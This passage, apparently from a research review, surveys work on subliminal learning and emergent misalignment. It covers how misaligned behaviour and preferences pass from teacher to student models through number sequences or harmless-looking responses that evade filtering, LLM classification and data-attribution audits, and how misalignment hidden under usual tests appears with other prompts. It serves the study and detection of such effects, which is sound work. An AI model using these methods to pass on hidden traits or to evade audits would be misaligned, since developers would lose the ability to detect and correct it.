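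Misalignment can spread in the same way. The teacher this time was a copy of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues also removed sequences containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of aligned teachers. The rate was about 8% when the student was trained instead on correct, harmless-looking reasoning about school mathematics problems.

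The effect did not reliably pass between different models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share the same initial parameters. Cloud and colleagues prove that a single small training step on any of the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher if both started from the same parameters. The argument is short when the student minimises squared error. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how the model's outputs on the number prompts respond to its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about JΔ. Imitating them moves the student in the direction J<sup>T</sup>JΔ, and the product of this movement with Δ is

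Δ<sup>T</sup>J<sup>T</sup>JΔ = ‖JΔ‖<sup>2</sup> ≥ 0.

If the student starts from different parameters, its J is different, so the product can be negative. The proof covers teachers that acquired their trait through training, not through an instruction.

Later work finds some transfer between different models, but the evidence is weak or disputed. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports weak transfer. Stronger cases come from a related method in which the teacher answers ordinary instructions instead of continuing numbers, but those answers seem to keep faint traces of the trait that a careful reader can often find. The pretraining checkpoint from which teacher and student start also matters. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), a preference for dogs passed between copies of small Pythia models more strongly at later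 checkpoints.

The fine-tuning method also matters a lot. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits how many directions it can change. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the strongest transfer at intermediate ranks and none when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found the strongest transfer at the lowest ranks. After training on the same 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. Full fine-tuning could also transmit the preference with far more data, so "artifact" is probably too strong. Repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect as adding new sequences, whereas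 a few dozen repeated examples were enough for the bad advice that Paulo and colleagues studied.

### Finding examples that look harmless

Judging the number sequences one at a time finds nothing because no sequence is about owls. The teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it is likely to write, and the change is visible only in comparison with what the same model would have written without the preference. Cloud and colleagues read the most common outputs and asked a language model to classify the examples, but neither method reliably found traces of the trait. Showing the original model the examples in a prompt, without training on them, did not shift its preferences.

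The dataset as a whole can still reveal the trait. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for an instruction that would make the numbers easier for the original model to predict. The model's average loss was 0.516 with its default instructions and 0.410 with the instruction the teacher had been given. The search found an instruction naming the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. It also succeeded on some datasets that had not changed the student's preferences. Finding a trait in the data is therefore not evidence that training on the data gave a model that trait.

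Gradient-based attribution should have an advantage here because it estimates an example's effect on a particular model and does not depend on what the text means. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, using three models with three animals each. They ranked the number sequences, trained one student on the top tenth and another on the bottom tenth, and compared how often the two named the target animal. They divided the difference by the effect of training on the full dataset, so a score of 0 means the ranking was useless.

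With whole sequences, EK-FAC worked fairly well on Qwen2.5-3B but poorly on Llama-3.2-1B, and on Olmo 3 7B it worked only for dogs. With individual tokens, it scored between 0.25 and 1.30 in every case. Averaging over a sequence probably hides the few tokens that matter. The tokens at which teachers with different favourite animals would have written different numbers gave a better signal overall. But finding those tokens requires the other teachers, which an investigator who doesn't know what trait to look for is unlikely to have. EK-FAC's token scores also sometimes failed, in that the tokens with the most negative scores transmitted the preference about as well as those with the most positive. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for when the methods work.

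Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, suggest another way to audit data. They gave teacher models a trait by adding a fixed direction to their activations, and found that the gradients of the resulting data correlated with that direction. This may help an auditor who suspects a particular trait, but students did not imitate a direction in the same way when their teachers had only been given an instruction.

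### When the text is not the source

In distillation, the text of an example is only part of what the student model learns from, because it also learns from the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each token. One model can therefore write the responses while another acts as the teacher. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, used this to separate the effect of the responses from the effect of the teacher. They trained one Qwen model to be misaligned when tutoring people about medicine and another to be misaligned when summarising text about sport. A student taught by the tutoring model gave misaligned answers 52.8% of the time when the tutoring model wrote the responses and 51.7% when the summarising model wrote them. For a student taught by the summarising model, the rates were 12.8% and 16.4% respectively.

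The data still affected how much misalignment the student picked up. With misaligned Llama teachers, ordinary fine-tuning on filtered responses to varied everyday prompts gave an average misalignment rate of 57.6%, compared with 25.6% for a larger set of mathematics problems and 6.7% before training. Misalignment spread even when the student wrote all the responses itself and the teacher only scored them. Removing the student's misaligned responses before each update did not help. An attribution method based only on the text would then attribute the misalignment to the student's own harmless responses, so the teacher has to be included among the possible causes.

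### The same response to a different request

The prompt in a training example can change the effect of an identical response. In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code from their emergent misalignment dataset but changed the users' messages to ask for it, for example to teach a class on security. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests. The researchers suggested that the request gives an innocent explanation for the code. Because the code's effect appears to depend on the prompt, an attribution score for the code alone would be meaningless.

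Inoculation prompting turns this observation into a training method. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, train a model with prompts that include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when the model is in use. In one test, they trained a small Gemma model on replies that praised users for correct solutions to mathematics problems, and the model also learned to agree with wrong solutions. It did so less often if the training prompts included an instruction to behave as if the user's solution was correct. Changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective.

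Instructions generally worked better if they produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training. The correlation was at least 0.57 in four of the five cases tested. This fits the idea that the model learns less from a response when the instruction already explains it. Unrelated instructions worked much less well, so changing the prompt was not enough by itself.

Askin and colleagues found that the type of request also affects where misalignment spreads. They fine-tuned each model on bad responses for one of twelve combinations of topic (medicine, finance or sport) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising). Misalignment spread easily to other topics but less easily to other tasks. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) finds that changing the format of the prompts, but not their content, can greatly change how much misalignment a dataset causes. Because many of the questions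 that Paulo and colleagues used ask for advice, they may favour training examples that give advice.

Task difficulty also matters, at least in an artificial setting. Askin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on made-up sequences, with one arbitrary pattern of answers standing for aligned behaviour and another for misaligned. Misalignment from fine-tuning spread further to other topics when the model had already learned the task well. When the share of misaligned examples in pretraining rose from 32.5% to 100%, misalignment on other topics rose from about 7% to 15% for the hardest task but changed little for the easiest. This comparison of difficulty covers only six tasks, but it also suggests that an example's effect depends on what the model learned before seeing it.

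### The prompts used to measure the behaviour

The results of the control experiment with insecure code look different under other test prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested models on the usual questions and again with prompts that resembled the training data. For models trained on a mixture whose benign part was ordinary chat, they asked for the answer as a piece of Python text.

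| Model | Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, usual questions | Misaligned answers, prompts like the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o | 90% insecure code, 10% chat | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% insecure code, 10% chat | at most about 2% | 43.3% |

Adding 10% ordinary chat to the training data almost eliminates the misalignment measured with the usual questions, but much of it still appears with the other prompts. Inoculation has the same weakness. In one experiment, a model trained with an instruction to adopt unexpected characters behaved normally without that instruction, but instructions with the opposite meaning could bring the unwanted character back. The teaching result is less general than the others, since GPT-4o trained on the same data gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time even with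 a teaching prompt.

Subliminal learning can depend even more on the test prompt. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen students on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, with different system prompts (the instructions that come before a conversation). The next table shows how often the students named the wolf at LoRA rank 32.

| System prompt in training | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested with no system prompt | Tested as "ChatGPT" |
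|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen …" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT …" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

An investigator who tested the second student as "Qwen" would conclude that the numbers had made it dislike wolves.

### What a score has to specify

An attribution score is therefore interpretable only if it comes with four pieces of information: the other training data, the order in which the model saw it, the model that training started from, and the prompts used to measure the behaviour. In place of v(S), one could write

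v(S, σ, θ<sub>0</sub>, Q),

where σ is the order, θ<sub>0</sub> the starting model and Q the set of test prompts. The training method is already part of v, so a change from LoRA to full fine-tuning gives a different v.

A developer can average over some of the four instead of fixing them all. Averaging over random orders is reasonable if the next run will shuffle the data again, but misleading if the bad examples always come last. Averaging over starting models is harder to justify, because the examples that matter often differ between models, and a developer usually wants to know about one model. For test prompts, a single average can hide the behaviour completely, so results for the usual questions are better reported separately from results for prompts that resemble the training data.

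A useful report might say that removing 200 named replies from a particular set of 6,000 lowered one model's rate of flattery from 30% to 12% on a published list of prompts, with the training order reshuffled in each of five runs. Another developer could check that claim and see which parts to retest before applying it to a different model.
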